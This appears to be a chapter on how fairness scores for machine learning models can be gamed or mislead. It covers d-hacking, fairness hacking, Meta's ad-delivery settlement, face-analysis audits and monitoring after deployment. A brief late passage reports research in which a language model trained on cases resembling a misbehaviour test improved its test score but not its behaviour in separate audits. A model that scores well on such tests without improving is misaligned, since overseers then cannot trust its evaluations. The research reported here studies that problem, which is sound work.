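Black, Gillis and Hall, in *D-Hacking* (2024), apply the same concern to discrimination. They define d-hacking as selecting a model because it scores well on fairness in a particular sample, when that result may not generalise, whether or not the developer intends to mislead. The term follows p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

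In their first experiment, they trained four types of model to have similar selection rates for men and women. They repeated this for ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets, using Boston mortgage records and a German credit dataset. The table compares each type's average gap with its gap on the division where logistic regression did best:

| Model | Mortgages, average | Mortgages, chosen division | Credit, average | Credit, chosen division |
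|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 5.0 |

Logistic regression had the largest average gap on both datasets, but a developer who reported only the chosen division could present it as the fairest. On the credit data, the four averages are so close that choosing logistic regression would do little harm, but the reported gap of 0.8 points would still be badly misleading. Each division also produced a new model, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement was luck in testing. For example, the mortgage model with a gap of 6.7 points may really have been fairer than the other nine.

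Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tested whether a model chosen for its small gap kept that advantage on unseen data. They trained 10,000 models for each combination of dataset, model type and search method. They then drew 100 at random, chose the one with the smallest gap on an evaluation set, and compared it with the average of the 100 on a separate test set, repeating the draw 2,000 times. Most search methods retrained the model on random resamples of the training data, while one changed only the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. The paper defines utility as the true positive rate minus a weighted false positive rate.

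| Dataset | Model and search | Change in gap, points | Change in utility, points | Choice also had the smallest gap on unseen data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Decision tree, resampling | −4.5 | −1.1 | 73% |
| Adult | Logistic regression, resampling | −1.7 | −1.9 | 64% |
| Adult | Random forest, random seed | −0.6 | +1.3 | 30% |
| Adult | Random forest, resampling | −1.0 | +1.2 | 37% |
| German Credit | Decision tree, resampling | −0.2 | −0.1 | 1.1% |
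| German Credit | Logistic regression, resampling | −1.4 | −0.6 | 1.8% |
| German Credit | Random forest, random seed | +0.2 | −0.3 | 0.4% |
| German Credit | Random forest, resampling | −0.6 | +0.3 | 1.3% |

On Adult, the large set of census records, all four reductions in the gap persisted and were statistically significant. None was significant on German Credit, where the sample was much smaller and the models had little disparity before the search. On that dataset, the search was hardly better than a random choice among 100 models, which would find the one with the smallest gap 1% of the time. The significance tests account for variation in which models the team drew, but not in which people were in the test set.

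Even on Adult, most of the random forest searches rejected a model that turned out to have a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues conclude that it may be unwise to penalise a firm merely for considering and rejecting such a model.

The same bias can mislead a court. Laufer and colleagues point out that a claimant with enough data can always construct a rule that looks better than the lender's. The rule could approve everyone who repaid in the old records and an equal share of each group among recent applicants. It would be perfectly accurate on the old records and show no disparity among the recent applicants, but it would be useless for anyone new. By the time of a lawsuit, there may be no unseen data left to test it on. They therefore want courts to ask whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to work on new people, and to be more sceptical of complex models.

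### Fairness hacking and multiverse analysis

A developer can also keep the model and change the test. In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) use the title term for choosing the metric or the list of groups after seeing the results. They trained a model on a US survey of medical spending to predict patients' use of health care, then compared Black and White patients on 12 metrics. Eight indicated bias against Black patients and four against White patients, so a dishonest analyst could support either conclusion.

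Choosing groups after seeing the results creates a different problem. An analyst who tests many traits has to require stronger evidence from each test to limit false alarms, but this can hide a real disparity. Without a correction, the 95% interval for the racial gap in true positive rates ran from −23.8 to −0.3 points, which excluded zero. With a correction for testing 134 traits, it ran from −33.4 to 9.3 points, which included zero. A company could therefore add irrelevant traits to its list until the result for race was no longer significant. An auditor needs to know which groups the company listed before it saw any results.

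Multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, makes such choices visible. The analyst lists every reasonable way to run a test, runs them all and publishes the full range of results. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, in *One Model Many Scores* (2024), applied it to models that predicted who had public health insurance in the United States. Their fairness score was the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates between racial groups, from 0 (no gap) to 1. They varied three choices:

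- whether to compare all racial groups or only White people with everyone else
- whether to leave small groups out of the test
- whether to test on everyone or on one of six subsets, such as residents of Los Angeles

These choices gave 28 evaluations of each model. For 94.5% of the 61,440 models, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 0.9. One fairly typical model scored 0.64 when the test covered everyone and compared all groups, but a perfect 0 in another evaluation.

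Very small groups probably explain much of this range. The two smallest racial groups together made up only 0.33% of the training data, and a group with one or two people in the test set can have an error rate of 0% or 100%. The analysis shows that a score depends heavily on how the model is evaluated, but it can't show which evaluation is right. Its result also depends on which evaluation choices are included. A developer could include only choices that give similar scores, while a critic could add absurd ones to make any result look unstable.

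### Why reused benchmarks have held up

Researchers have reused some image test sets for years without the severe overfitting that theory allows. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for two of them, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Models' accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 images and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet images. But models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, by even larger margins. If researchers had mainly been tuning their models to the old test sets, the later models should have lost part of their lead. The drop is more likely due to the new images being slightly harder.

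Competition results are similar. Also in 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues examined more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reports that public and private scores generally move in parallel, although both vary considerably and some competitions show large differences between them. In the photo competition that Blum and Hardt analysed, 200 teams made 1,785 usable submissions, which were scored on 3,600 public examples. The leading teams' public scores were, if anything, slightly worse than their private ones.

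Blum and Hardt suggest one reason, which is that competitors are in effect following the Ladder if they use the leaderboard only to check whether a new model clearly beats their best one. The leading models in that competition also tended to fail on the same photographs, so picking the model with the highest score benefited less from chance.

This reassurance applies only partly to disparities. Correlated errors should help there too, and the Adult results show that an improvement can survive when groups are large. But the image benchmarks rank models by their accuracy on at least 10,000 pictures, while a disparity may depend on a few dozen people. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) randomly divided each dataset 20 times and found that pass-or-fail verdicts based on a fixed threshold varied with the division and with group size. Some groups defined by several traits had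 no members in the test set.

Recent theory also makes group size central. Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, limit the expected error by how much information about the data has influenced the final model. The information from successive rounds adds up, and a decision to stop counts too if it involved another look at the data. Suppose a team learns only "pass" or "fail" from each of r tests on the same n members of a group. Their general bound then limits the expected error in the group's measured selection rate to

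√((r + 1) × ln 2 / (2n))

After ten tests, the error bound is 2 points for a group of 10,000 but 20 points for a group of 100. The actual error may be much smaller, but the team cannot rely on that.

### Defences and their costs

Fresh data are the most reliable defence, because no earlier choice could have depended on them, but they are slow to collect. Confirming that a repair has halved a 5-point gap can require about 10,000 people per group in each round, as calculated earlier. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, the team has to wait for about 500,000 applications. Lenders may also wait years to learn who repays, which delays any check of error rates.

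A sealed final test takes fewer resources. At the start, someone outside the team locks away part of the data and opens it only after the team has chosen its model. An ordinary confidence interval is then valid, provided the team tests only once. But the team can't use the sealed data for training or repair, and small groups may not have enough people for both those uses and the test. If a team has data on 500 members of a group and seals the data on 100 of them, the standard error of a 25% selection rate in the final test is 4.3 percentage points. A team whose model fails also needs a new sealed set, and each further attempt gives a bad model another chance to pass by luck. If that chance is 10% per test, the model has a 41% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests.

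Fixing the metrics and groups in advance prevents most fairness hacking. Black and colleagues recommend registering the planned fairness tests and documenting every analysis. But a team may learn only later what it should have measured, as Amsterdam did with parents. A sensible rule would let the team add tests but never drop any, and require it to confirm findings from the added tests on new data.

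An organisation can slow overfitting to a test set by capping the number of tests, rounding the scores, or using the Ladder or Thresholdout algorithms. These measures give the team less help with repairs, since a result of "fail" does not show which group did badly or by how much. The team can use a separate development set for detailed diagnosis and keep the protected test data for release decisions. Averaging over many random splits of the data gives a steadier estimate than using one split, but Dwork and colleagues point out that such methods do not solve the problem of adaptive reuse.

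All these defences assume the test data represent the people the model will assess. In the second experiment in *D-Hacking*, Black and colleagues trained models on mortgage records from one part of Boston and tested them both there and in another part. The gap between men and women rose from 1.0 points in the first area to 5.9 in the second for the random forest, and from 8.7 to 30.6 for logistic regression. A sealed test from the first area would not have detected either increase.

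## When the score improves and the harm does not

Fresh test data can show that an improvement was luck, but not whether a real improvement helped anyone. Suppose an employer interviews 300 of every 1,000 men who apply and 200 of every 1,000 women, and hires one in five interviewees. It hires 60 men and 40 women, so the ratio of women to men is 0.67 for both interviews and jobs. A regulator then starts to check interviews, and the employer interviews another 100 women per 1,000 but hires none of them. The interview ratio rises to 1, and data from any number of new applicants would confirm the rise, but the ratio for jobs stays at 0.67.

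This is an example of Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the example, interviews were a good guide to jobs only while the employer interviewed people in order to hire some of them.

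Splitting the total error in two separates this problem from overfitting to the test data:

measured score − real outcome = (measured score − true score) + (true score − real outcome)

Suppose the regulator checks a sample of applicants and measures an interview ratio of 1.04. The job ratio is 0.67, so the total error is 0.37. Of this, 0.04 comes from the choice of sample and shrinks as the sample grows. This part also includes chance gains from trying many models. The other 0.33 is the difference between the interview and job ratios, which the regulator can find only by counting jobs.

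A score can improve without the harm shrinking even when nobody cheats. Training with a fairness penalty favors whatever changes most easily lower the total loss, and a team that keeps every change that improves a score does much the same by hand. A metric can also be a poor proxy before anyone optimizes for it, as health costs were for medical need.

### How Meta's Variance Reduction System works

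The best-documented case of a company repairing a deployed model to meet a numerical fairness target comes from advertising. An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, but Meta's algorithms determine which members of that audience see the ad. Meta (2023) explains that people's interests and activity can affect how ads reach different groups, even without demographic targeting.

In June 2022, the US government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids discrimination in housing and housing ads. It was the government's first challenge to algorithmic bias under that law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* The parties settled within days. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty, and stopped using a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing audience. It also agreed to build the Variance Reduction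 System (VRS), which it launched for housing ads in January 2023.

The system compares two sets of shares. A group's delivery ratio is its share of an ad's impressions, meaning the times the ad appears on somebody's screen. Its eligible ratio is its share of all the ad impressions, from any advertiser, that the target audience received over the previous 30 days. The settlement's measure of disparity is

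variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose men receive 0.4 of an ad's impressions and women receive 0.6, while each group's eligible ratio is 0.5. The variance, which here is not the usual statistical measure, is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. A tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible ratios.

The eligible ratio depends on how much each group uses Meta's platforms as well as on its size. If an audience has equal numbers of men and women but the women account for 60% of all ad impressions, an ad that gets 60% of its impressions from women has a variance of zero.

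To reduce the variance, Meta adjusts the advertiser's bids. Each chance to show an ad triggers an auction between ads, which the ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. Suppose an ad has a bid of 10 and a quality score of 0.05, and Meta's model predicts a 2% chance that one woman will click and a 1% chance that one man will. The ad's total value is 0.25 for the woman and 0.15 for the man. If the best rival ad has a total value of 0.20 in both auctions, only the woman sees the ad.

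The VRS multiplies the bid by another number. A multiplier of 1.6 for the man raises the total value to 0.21, so he sees the ad too. A multiplier of 0.7 for the woman lowers it to 0.19, so she no longer sees it. Both changes move the delivery ratio in the same direction, but the first adds a viewer and the second removes one.

A machine learning model determines whether to adjust each bid up or down. It receives the latest variance measurement and a numerical summary of the potential viewer, but not that person's recorded sex or race. Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and postal code.

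### The targets and the outside check

The settlement set targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance stays within a limit. The targets rose in three stages during 2023. The table gives the first and last stages for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, alongside the results for May to August 2024 from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024):

| Variance within | Target, April 2023 | Target, December 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
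|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, by sex | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| 5%, by sex | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| 10%, by estimated race | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| 5%, by estimated race | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta proposed and paid the consulting firm Guidehouse, and the Justice Department accepted it. Every four months, Meta sent Guidehouse impression counts for each housing ad, broken down by group. Guidehouse recalculated the variance and coverage, and its coverage figures for this period matched Meta's exactly. It also built artificial data to test Meta's sampling and race estimates. In those data, coverage was sensitive to the probability threshold for assigning a race to a user, but Guidehouse considered Meta's threshold of 50% reasonable.

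Guidehouse carefully checked whether Meta met the targets. But it ran no ads of its own and received no cost data, so it could do little to verify the impression counts and could not tell how much the improvement cost advertisers.

### What the test ads showed

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, by researchers at Princeton and the University of Southern California, tested the system by running two copies of each ad. One copy was labelled as a housing ad, which should switch the system on, and the other had no label. Meta requires real housing ads to carry the label, so the researchers used six ads for other things, including a hair product, golf and education. They tested each ad for race and for gender on three audiences, which gave 36 pairs. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records and contained equal numbers of Black men, Black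 women, White men and White women. Every ad ran for 24 hours with a budget of $20.

The system did reduce the variance. For race, the variance exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs without the system. With the system, it never exceeded 10% and was below 5% in 15 pairs. For gender, there was less variance to reduce, because it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without the system.

The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they used the average mix the system delivered, which was 42% Black and 58% White. This partly assumes the conclusion, because any system that gave every ad the same mix would score well against its own average. The result shows that the VRS pulled different ads towards a common mix, but not that this was the right mix.

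With the system on, an ad reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. These are nearly the same finding, since reaching 9.82% fewer people with the same budget raises the cost per person by about 11%.

An ad can reach more people in one group even when its total reach falls. Suppose an ad reaches 620 Black and 380 White people without the system. If the system cuts total reach by 9.8% and the Black share falls to 43.5%, the ad reaches about 392 Black and 510 White people, so 130 more White people see it. To check for such gains, the researchers counted the people reached in each group for the hair product ad, which they expected to go mainly to Black women. In four of six pairs, three of them gender pairs, the ad reached fewer people in both groups, which is levelling down. In a fifth pair, it reached far fewer people in one group without a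 corresponding gain for the other.

These were small, short campaigns for products other than housing. The two copies of each ad went to different people so that the copies would not compete with each other, but this meant they faced different rival ads. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the system can reduce reach than of how much it reduces the reach of a typical housing ad.

Meta had extended the VRS voluntarily to employment and credit ads, for which the settlement set no targets. The researchers labelled the hair product ad in each way and compared the audiences:

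| Label | Black share of impressions |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Credit or employment | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The variance from the estimated eligible ratio of 42% was still 13 to 18% under the credit and employment labels. The test used only one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that the system did much less where nobody enforced a target.

### Gaps in the settlement's terms

Meta could meet the targets without giving more people fair access to housing ads, because the settlement counts impressions instead of people. The evaluation gives the example of an ad that appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, the ad's variance is zero. The formula also uses only shares, not totals, so an ad with 500 impressions for each sex scores the same as one with 5,000 for each.

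Coverage gives every ad above the minimum size equal weight, so Meta could meet an 81% target while leaving the largest 19% of ads uncorrected. The researchers estimated the effect using 32,867 political ads with 1.3 billion impressions. Leaving out the largest 19% would exempt 78.9% of the impressions, whereas leaving out a random 19% would exempt about 19%. Political ads may differ from housing ads, and the researchers say only that the terms allow this, not that Meta did it. They recommend setting separate targets for small and large ads and having the outside reviewer check which ads miss them.

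The VRS also measures only sex and race, although the complaint alleged discrimination by religion, disability, family status and national origin as well. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that the VRS doesn't address combinations of traits. Suppose Black men, Black women, White men and White women each make up 25% of the eligible audience, and an ad gives half its impressions to Black men and half to White women. The variance is zero for both sex and race, but no Black women see the ad.

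The higher cost may be avoidable. The researchers also tested splitting an ad's budget between separate campaigns for each group. This reached more people in every group than the VRS did and cost advertisers less. *Into the Unknown* (2026) points out that the advertiser can then choose what counts as fair, for example by matching the local population. Somebody still has to know or estimate who belongs to which group. Meta also bars housing advertisers from targeting by gender or postal code, so it would have to split the campaigns itself or change that rule.

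### The case for the system, and the end of oversight

The U.S. Department of Justice called the settlement groundbreaking in *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. The department had concluded that the VRS would substantially reduce the differences between ads' eligible and actual audiences. The agreement put Meta's ad targeting and delivery under court oversight for the first time, with published targets and an outside reviewer. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023) wrote that Meta could not wait for agreement on how to define fairness in advertising while people faced possible discrimination. Meta also stressed that the system protects privacy by measuring race only in aggregate and adding random noise.

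Both sides' evidence can be right because it measures different harms. The targets measure racial skew in an ad's audience fairly directly, and the test ads confirm that the system reduced it. But the targets leave out the number of people reached in each group, which matters more if the harm is that some people never hear about a home they could have rented. An antidiscrimination law mainly addresses the first harm, so the Justice Department had a reason to measure each group's share of the audience. It could still have required a minimum reach to stop Meta from balancing an audience by shrinking it.

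The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) wrote to the court that the settlement's term would end on June 27, 2026. Later public accounts mention neither an extension nor whether Meta still meets the targets. *Fairness Drift* (2026), published in November, describes court oversight as running through June 2026 but does not cover what followed. The Department's page about the case, last updated in January 2025, lists outside reports only up to December 2024.

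Meta's rules for advertisers seem to have stayed the same. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded changes to only two of the 39 sentences on the relevant page between June 28 and August 1. But that page doesn't show how strongly Meta adjusts the bids. If the court's oversight has lapsed, Meta can set its own standard for housing ads, as it already did for employment and credit ads.

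### The CelebSet audit and narrow repair

Companies can also treat public audits as targets. In 2018, *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found that Microsoft's face analysis service misjudged the gender of 20.8% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. A 2019 follow-up found that Amazon's service misjudged the gender of 31.4% of darker-skinned women. Both companies released new versions.

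Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, then tested both services on several tasks, using CelebSet, the collection of celebrity photographs that the *Two-Face* audit later damaged with filters. They added Clarifai, a company that no public audit had covered. The table gives the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best-served and worst-served of four groups defined by sex and skin type:

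| Service | Gender | Age | Name | Smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 | 29.47 | 3.90 | 8.02 |
| Amazon | 0.50 | 29.10 | 6.71 | 9.75 |
| Clarifai | 19.10 | 11.21 | 10.50 | 3.00 |

Microsoft and Amazon had almost no gap left on gender, the task that earlier audits had publicised. With 400 photographs per group, 0.25 points is one photograph and 0.50 points is two. Their gaps on age were about 29 points, and both services did worst on darker-skinned women. Clarifai had a gap of 19 points on gender. Raji and colleagues write that this pattern may imply that audits lead companies to repair only the tasks the public has seen them fail.

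The pattern fits that explanation but does not prove it. No earlier audit had measured the age gaps on these photographs, so they may once have been even larger, and the companies may have narrowed them too. Age is also harder to judge. Microsoft was right on 99.94% of photographs for gender, which leaves no room for a large gap, but on only 74% for age. Clarifai is a single comparison, and its lower overall accuracy on gender, 86%, might explain its larger gap without any effect from audits. To show narrow repair, auditors would need results for both tasks before and after the publicity, on the same photographs, from several audited and unaudited companies.

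A better score on this task may not reduce harm at all. Raji and colleagues point out that software which assigns everyone to one of two genders excludes non-binary people and can harm transgender people, whether or not its answer counts as correct. They cite transgender Uber drivers whom face analysis had locked out of their accounts. Equal error rates for men and women would not have helped those drivers.

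Testing other tasks exposed the gap on age, but some weaknesses don't appear in accuracy on any task. All three services could name celebrities in photographs, so Raji and colleagues examined which celebrities two of the services could recognise. White people made up 74% of the celebrities on Clarifai's list and an estimated 37% of those on Microsoft's. CelebSet couldn't reveal these proportions because it contains only very famous people, in four groups of equal size.

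### Hiring records resampled to parity

A team that repairs hiring data can reach parity in the records without changing who gets a job. Suppose 100 men and 100 women applied to an employer, which hired 50 of the men and only the 30 women who had never taken a career break. The team copies the records of hired women until the data contain 70 hired and 70 rejected women. Both sexes now have a hiring rate of 50% in the data, which therefore pass a parity check.

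The extra 40 records describe the same 30 women. A model that learns the records perfectly will still reject every woman with a career break. If new applicants resemble the original ones, the model will select 50% of men and 30% of women, a ratio of 0.6.

If the team resamples the test records in the same way, even a million of them will still show parity, so it has to test the model on applicants in their natural proportions. It should also compare women with and without career breaks, because a later repair could raise women's overall selection rate and still exclude everyone who has taken a break.

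### Fair decisions with unequal routes to approval

Two groups of loan applicants can have equal approval rates even when rejected members of one group would have to change much more to be approved. Recourse is a change that would turn a rejection into an approval, such as paying off a debt. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* examined whether repairing predictions also makes recourse fairer. It covered 3,357 cases across five datasets on credit and income, three types of model and three programs that search for changes a rejected person could make.

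On one set of credit records, reweighting a linear model brought the ratio of the two groups' true positive rates from 1.33 to exactly 1. But across all the datasets, reweighting increased the average extra distance disadvantaged people had to cover to reach a successful profile from 0.0076 to 0.0121, on a scale from 0 to 1. Resampling to equalise group sizes raised it to 0.0125. The study suggests, but did not test, that the disadvantaged group has few examples near the new boundary, so the nearest successful profile is further away.

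The repairs differed in distance by statistically significant but small amounts. The measure also records any burden on the advantaged group as zero, so chance variation pushes its average above zero even when recourse is fair.

The study favours preferential resampling, which adds or drops examples near the decision boundary. It had smaller gaps on two other measures, the number of features to change and the margin by which the changed profile clears the cut-off, although the differences between repairs on those measures were not statistically significant. It also overcorrected some predictions. On the Adult census records, it raised women's true positive rate from about 0.92 times men's to between 1.6 and 1.8 times, far outside the study's acceptable range of 0.80 to 1.25. A lender would have had to check both predictions and recourse to find this overcorrection and the longer routes to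 approval under reweighting.

### Robustness to the tested change only

Robustness scores have the same weakness when a team trains a model against one kind of distortion. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues trained neural networks on distorted photographs. The networks recognised objects better than people did under the distortion they had trained on, but did extremely poorly under others. Training on scattered black and white dots did not make them robust to uniform random noise, although the two look similar to a person.

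A limit on the size of a change can also be misleading. A model may resist every alteration that changes each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps. But moving a black object on a white background one pixel sideways changes some pixels by all 255 steps. A person would hardly notice the shift, even though it is far outside the range the robustness score covers.

Searches for harmful changes to a model's input usually follow the model's gradient, which shows how small input changes affect the error. A defence that makes the gradient useless can make these searches fail even though harmful changes still exist. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences presented at a leading conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on this effect. Using attacks adapted to each defence, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, under the limits that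 the defences' developers had set.

Testing on more photographs with the original search would not have revealed any of this. The researchers needed a different distortion in the first case and a search designed around the defence in the last.

### Training on cases like the test

Developers face a similar problem when they train language models to behave well. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) used a test that put older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, in fictional dilemmas where it could misbehave. Training directly on similar cases improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits, so the higher score was a poor guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere.

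Training the model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a task unlike the test, cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero. A good score is therefore stronger evidence of real improvement when the training was less like the test. A fairness team can record which kinds of test case resemble its training examples and report results on the others separately.

### Choosing a check that the repair did not target

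The checks that exposed these failures measured something the repair was not designed to improve, such as people reached instead of impressions, or age instead of gender. A team can plan for this by asking how somebody could improve the chosen score without helping anyone, then adding a second measure that would reveal it. For Meta's targets, one way is to show an ad to fewer people, so the second measure should be the number of people reached in each group. For the employer at the start of this section, the second measure is the number of women hired.

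The second measure can also become a target. If a regulator rewards reach, a platform can show ads to people who scroll past without reading them. An auditor could keep some checks secret until the developer has finished the repair. Lodging them with a third party beforehand would prevent accusations that the auditor chose them to fit the results. But a company can reasonably object to penalties under a standard it has never seen, so secret checks are better suited to finding problems than to deciding who has broken the rules.

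Auditors can also examine how a company works instead of relying on its scores. Raji and colleagues cite studies of tax compliance in Australia and Malaysia, where auditors looked at companies' internal practices as well as their final accounts, and the companies went on to pay more of their taxes. For a machine learning model, the auditor could ask which repairs the team tried and rejected, and whether anyone measured the effects on groups that the chosen metric leaves out.

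## Monitoring after deployment

A model that passes every test before release can still become unfair in use, as the reversal in Amsterdam's live pilot suggests. Monitoring means repeating the measurements on live decisions so that a team can notice such a change early and look for its cause.

### What to log, when to check and how to respond

A team needs a log of past decisions to calculate past error rates. For each decision, the log should contain the date, the inputs, the model's score, the cut-off, the model version and what staff finally decided. The team adds the true outcome once it is known. It also needs people's protected characteristics, which it can keep in a separate file that few staff can open.

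Few developers seem to log enough to monitor fairness after deployment. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 public software projects that showed some concern for responsible AI. Only 118 of the projects' 5,733 calls to specialised libraries concerned fairness, and the developers did not log fairness metrics. Companies' internal code may differ, though.

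A team can recompute selection rates every week because they need no outcomes, but it can compute error rates only after outcomes arrive. How often to check also depends on how fast a model might deteriorate. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes models for predicting hospital deaths that stayed effective for over a year after training and then declined gradually. But early in the coronavirus pandemic, alerts from one sepsis model rose by 43%, and its users temporarily switched it off. A yearly check would have caught that change too late, but very frequent checks give noisier results because each covers fewer people.

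Before launch, the team should decide how large a gap raises an alarm and who must respond. After an alarm, it makes sense to look first for a simple fault, such as a broken data feed, and then to check whether the gap persists on more cases. If the gap is real, the team can start a new round of repair, return to an earlier version or suspend the model.

*An AI-Assisted Tool to Predict Continuous Glucose Monitor Adherence in Children*, a trial protocol from Oman, has a committee review the tool's performance every six months by sex, age, region and type of insulin treatment. If the committee finds a meaningful disparity, the trial stops using the tool for the affected group while the developers recalibrate it. The plan for any later use also includes conditions for withdrawing the tool altogether. Pausing the tool for one group protects its members from bad predictions but also denies them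 any benefit, so the plan works only if the ordinary care they return to is adequate.

### Finding out what changed

The right response depends on whether the population, the labels or the model changed:

| What changed | Example | How to check | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | More self-employed people apply | Compare recent inputs with those in the test data | Test on current applicants, and retrain if necessary |
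| Labels | A new rule changes what counts as an error | Ask current staff to judge a sample of old files again | Relabel the data and retrain |
| Model | A supplier installs a new version | Run a fixed set of inputs and compare the outputs | Audit the new version or restore the old one |

A change in the population can create a disparity even if the model treats similar people alike. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of employed and 30% of self-employed applicants whose files contain no errors. If 20% of these applicants are self-employed in both group A and group B, the model wrongly flags 14% of them in each group. If the self-employed share in group B then rises to 50%, the rate for group B rises to 20%, 6 points above the rate for group A.

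Statisticians divide changes in the data slightly differently, into covariate shift, label shift and concept drift (*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, 2025). In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relationship to the outcome does not. In label shift, the base rate changes, but people with the same outcome still have the same mix of inputs. In concept drift, the relationship itself changes, for example because a new treatment saves patients who would previously have died. Judging old files again would not reveal concept drift, so the team would have to compare the outcomes of past and present patients with similar inputs.

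### Why a weekly significance test raises false alarms

An ordinary test at the 5% level wrongly rejects a fair model 5% of the time. If a team runs the test every week on new data, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%.

Testing all the data collected so far, instead of only the latest week's, makes false alarms less likely because successive tests share data. But the chance of at least one false alarm is still about a third after 52 tests, and it keeps rising as long as the team keeps testing. Tracking several groups and metrics raises it further.

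A team could divide the 5% by 52 and run each test at roughly the 0.1% level. This limits false alarms for the year, but the gap then has to reach 3.3 standard errors instead of 1.96, so real problems take longer to detect. The team also has to know in advance how many tests it will run.

### Adding up the excess: the CUSUM monitor

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from factory quality control that looks for a persistent excess over a tolerated level. After each period, the team updates a running total:

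new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + gap − limit − slack)

The limit is the largest gap the team tolerates. The slack is a small extra allowance that stops minor fluctuations from adding up. Suppose the limit is 0.10, the slack is 0.01 and the monitor raises an alarm when the total exceeds 0.10. The table compares a steady gap of 0.14 with a single bad month:

| Period | Steady gap | Total | Gap with one bad month | Total |
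|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.12 (alarm) | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The steady gap adds 0.03 to the total each period and triggers the alarm in the fourth. The single bad month does not trigger it, because the total falls again afterwards. If the gap can go in either direction, the team needs a separate total for each direction.

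A CUSUM monitor that runs long enough will eventually raise a false alarm. Users therefore choose its settings by weighing the average number of periods before a false alarm, called the in-control average run length, against the delay in detecting a real change. In the example, suppose the true gap is exactly 0.10. With about 1,000 people per group, the standard error of each measurement is 0.02 and the average time to a false alarm is about 930 periods. With about 250 people per group, the standard error doubles to 0.04 and the average falls to about 27 periods. Settings that suit one office can therefore raise false alarms too often to be useful in a smaller one.

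Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) got a similar result from the simulations in *KAISEN*. They ran CUSUM monitors on artificial patient data for 16 diseases, tracking the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. At their reference setting, the monitors raised 27 false alarms and missed eight real changes. These errors depended much more on which random set of patients the simulation drew than on the disease. An alarm threshold that worked for one set of patients could fail for another, so a hospital should choose its threshold using its own past data.

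### Betting against the model's fairness

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a test that a team can check after every decision without inflating the risk of a false alarm. An imaginary gambler bets that the model treats two groups differently:

1. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1.
2. Before seeing the next pair of decisions, one from each group, the gambler uses earlier results to choose a bet, λ, between −0.5 and 0.5. A positive bet wins if the model favours group A.
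3. The wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ × (decision for A − decision for B), where a decision is 1 if the model selects the person and 0 if it does not.
4. If the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted risk of a false alarm, the test rejects fairness. Otherwise the gambler returns to step 2.

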